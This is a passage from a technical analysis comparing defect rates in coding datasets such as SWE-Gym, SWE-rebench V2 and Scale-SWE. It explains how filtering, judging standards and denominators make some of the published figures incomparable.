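Filtering a dataset lowers later figures for a defect if it removes tasks with that defect, and raises them if it removes good tasks. Wu and colleagues found wrong outputs in 12.7% of the tasks they sampled after dropping 36.9% of their tasks. The share would probably have been higher without that filtering. The SWE-Gym pool leaves out tasks that the model always solves, so its 54% share of never-solved tasks is higher than it would be in the full dataset.

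A filter may also do little to remove the defect in question. Filtering for unclear issues had already removed a fifth of SWE-rebench V2's tasks, but the dataset still has the highest flawed share of the three judged sets. Liu and colleagues used only Python tasks, and their 6,584 from this dataset are nearly all it has, so they can't have removed many Python tasks with B labels first.

A figure based on failed attempts depends on which model made them. On the same 300 SWE-rebench V2 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 left 67.3% unsolved after three attempts and gpt-oss-120b left 85.7%, so at least 18 percentage points of the second figure reflect the weaker model or chance. The 67.3% would also shrink with more attempts, since Opus solved 25% of the tasks in one attempt and 33% in three.

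The 39% and 54% figures cover the same 1,875 SWE-Gym tasks but come from judges with different standards. *PAIChecker* reports 39%, based on human labels. The 54% comes from the audit by Zhang and colleagues, in which either of two models could flag any assertion. For a test suite with 20 assertions, such an audit has 20 chances to find a flaw, while a person labelling the task as a whole might easily overlook one. The two models agreed well on which tasks to flag, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80.

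The audit wasn't simply stricter across the board, however. As noted earlier, the two groups were also looking for different problems.

Contest problems also specify more than repository tasks do. A contest problem normally defines the correct output for every input, so a fair test can use any input. An issue usually describes one symptom and leaves the rest to the programmer. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the 12.7% for X-Coder and the 55% for SWE-Gym. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, which also affects how tasks can be repaired. They repaired nearly all their tasks by changing the statement, while a contest problem with a wrong expected output needs a new test.

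That pair is a rough comparison because the tasks, the judges and the earlier filters all differ. Scale-SWE and SWE-rebench V2 can be compared more fairly because the same judge examined both. Scale-SWE had an agent write each issue from the tests, so that it would mention what the tests check. The judge kept 4.8% of Scale-SWE tasks with a rewritten issue, compared with 8.9% for SWE-rebench V2. Even so, 18.1% of the Scale-SWE tasks have over-restrictive tests. An issue can describe the right behaviour in full while the tests still accept only one way of programming it.

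### Two figures on the same denominator

The 55% for SWE-Gym and the 29.5% for the three judged sets are the most comparable figures in the table. Both count tasks whose tests can reject a correct fix, rely mainly on running fixes that a model wrote, and exclude tasks that the researchers had removed beforehand. To compare them, we can use every published task as the denominator and calculate each rate twice, assuming first that none of the unjudged tasks are flawed and then that all of them are.

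| | SWE-Gym | Three judged sets | SWE-rebench V2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tasks that entered the study | 2,438 | 21,099 | 6,584 |
| Tasks judged | 2,001 | 17,861 | 5,308 |
| Tests can reject a correct fix | 1,091 | 5,261 | 2,342 |
| Share of judged tasks | 55% | 29% | 44% |
| Share of published tasks, if no unjudged task is flawed | 45% | 25% | 36% |
| Share of published tasks, if every unjudged task is flawed | 63% | 40% | 55% |

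SWE-Gym's range of 45% to 63% doesn't overlap with the range of 25% to 40% for the three sets, so the tasks the researchers removed can't account for the whole gap.

Part of the difference may come from how Liu and colleagues recorded their verdicts. Each task has one verdict, so a task whose tests are both too loose and too strict may count only as too loose. But the 29.5% would reach SWE-Gym's level only if the tests for about 84% of the tasks with loose tests also rejected correct fixes, which seems very unlikely. The judge noted a missing requirement in only 3.8% of those tasks, and in at least one published example it checked a correct fix and found that the fix passed.

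The type of dataset probably matters more. SWE-rebench V2, like SWE-Gym, pairs real issues with the tests from the pull requests that resolved them, and its range of 36% to 55% overlaps with SWE-Gym's. The combined figure is lower mainly because Scale-SWE supplies half of the judged tasks and R2E-Gym has few flawed ones. A single average for "repository training sets" would depend heavily on which datasets it included.

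### Figures that cannot be compared

TACO's 19% is a share of correct programs and SWE-Gym's 55% is a share of tasks, so changing the denominator does not make them comparable. The figures for TACO, CodeContests and HardTests can be compared with one another because they come from the same human programs.

The 60% for APPS and the 30.0% for loose tests describe wrong programs that pass. They don't measure how often correct programs fail, so they can't be compared with the figures for flawed or unsolvable tasks. The 6.6% for HardTests describes reference solutions rather than tasks.

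The two figures for small models failing eight times in a row also aren't comparable. SWE-Gym's 54% is a share of tasks, which a 9-billion-parameter model attempted before training. R2E-Gym's 35% is a share of the attempts by a 4-billion-parameter model during the first 127 updates of a training run. The model was changing during those updates, and Liu and colleagues were retiring tasks that it had mastered or repeatedly failed. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that R2E-Gym has fewer unsolvable tasks than SWE-Gym, although the judges' verdicts suggest that it has fewer flawed ones.
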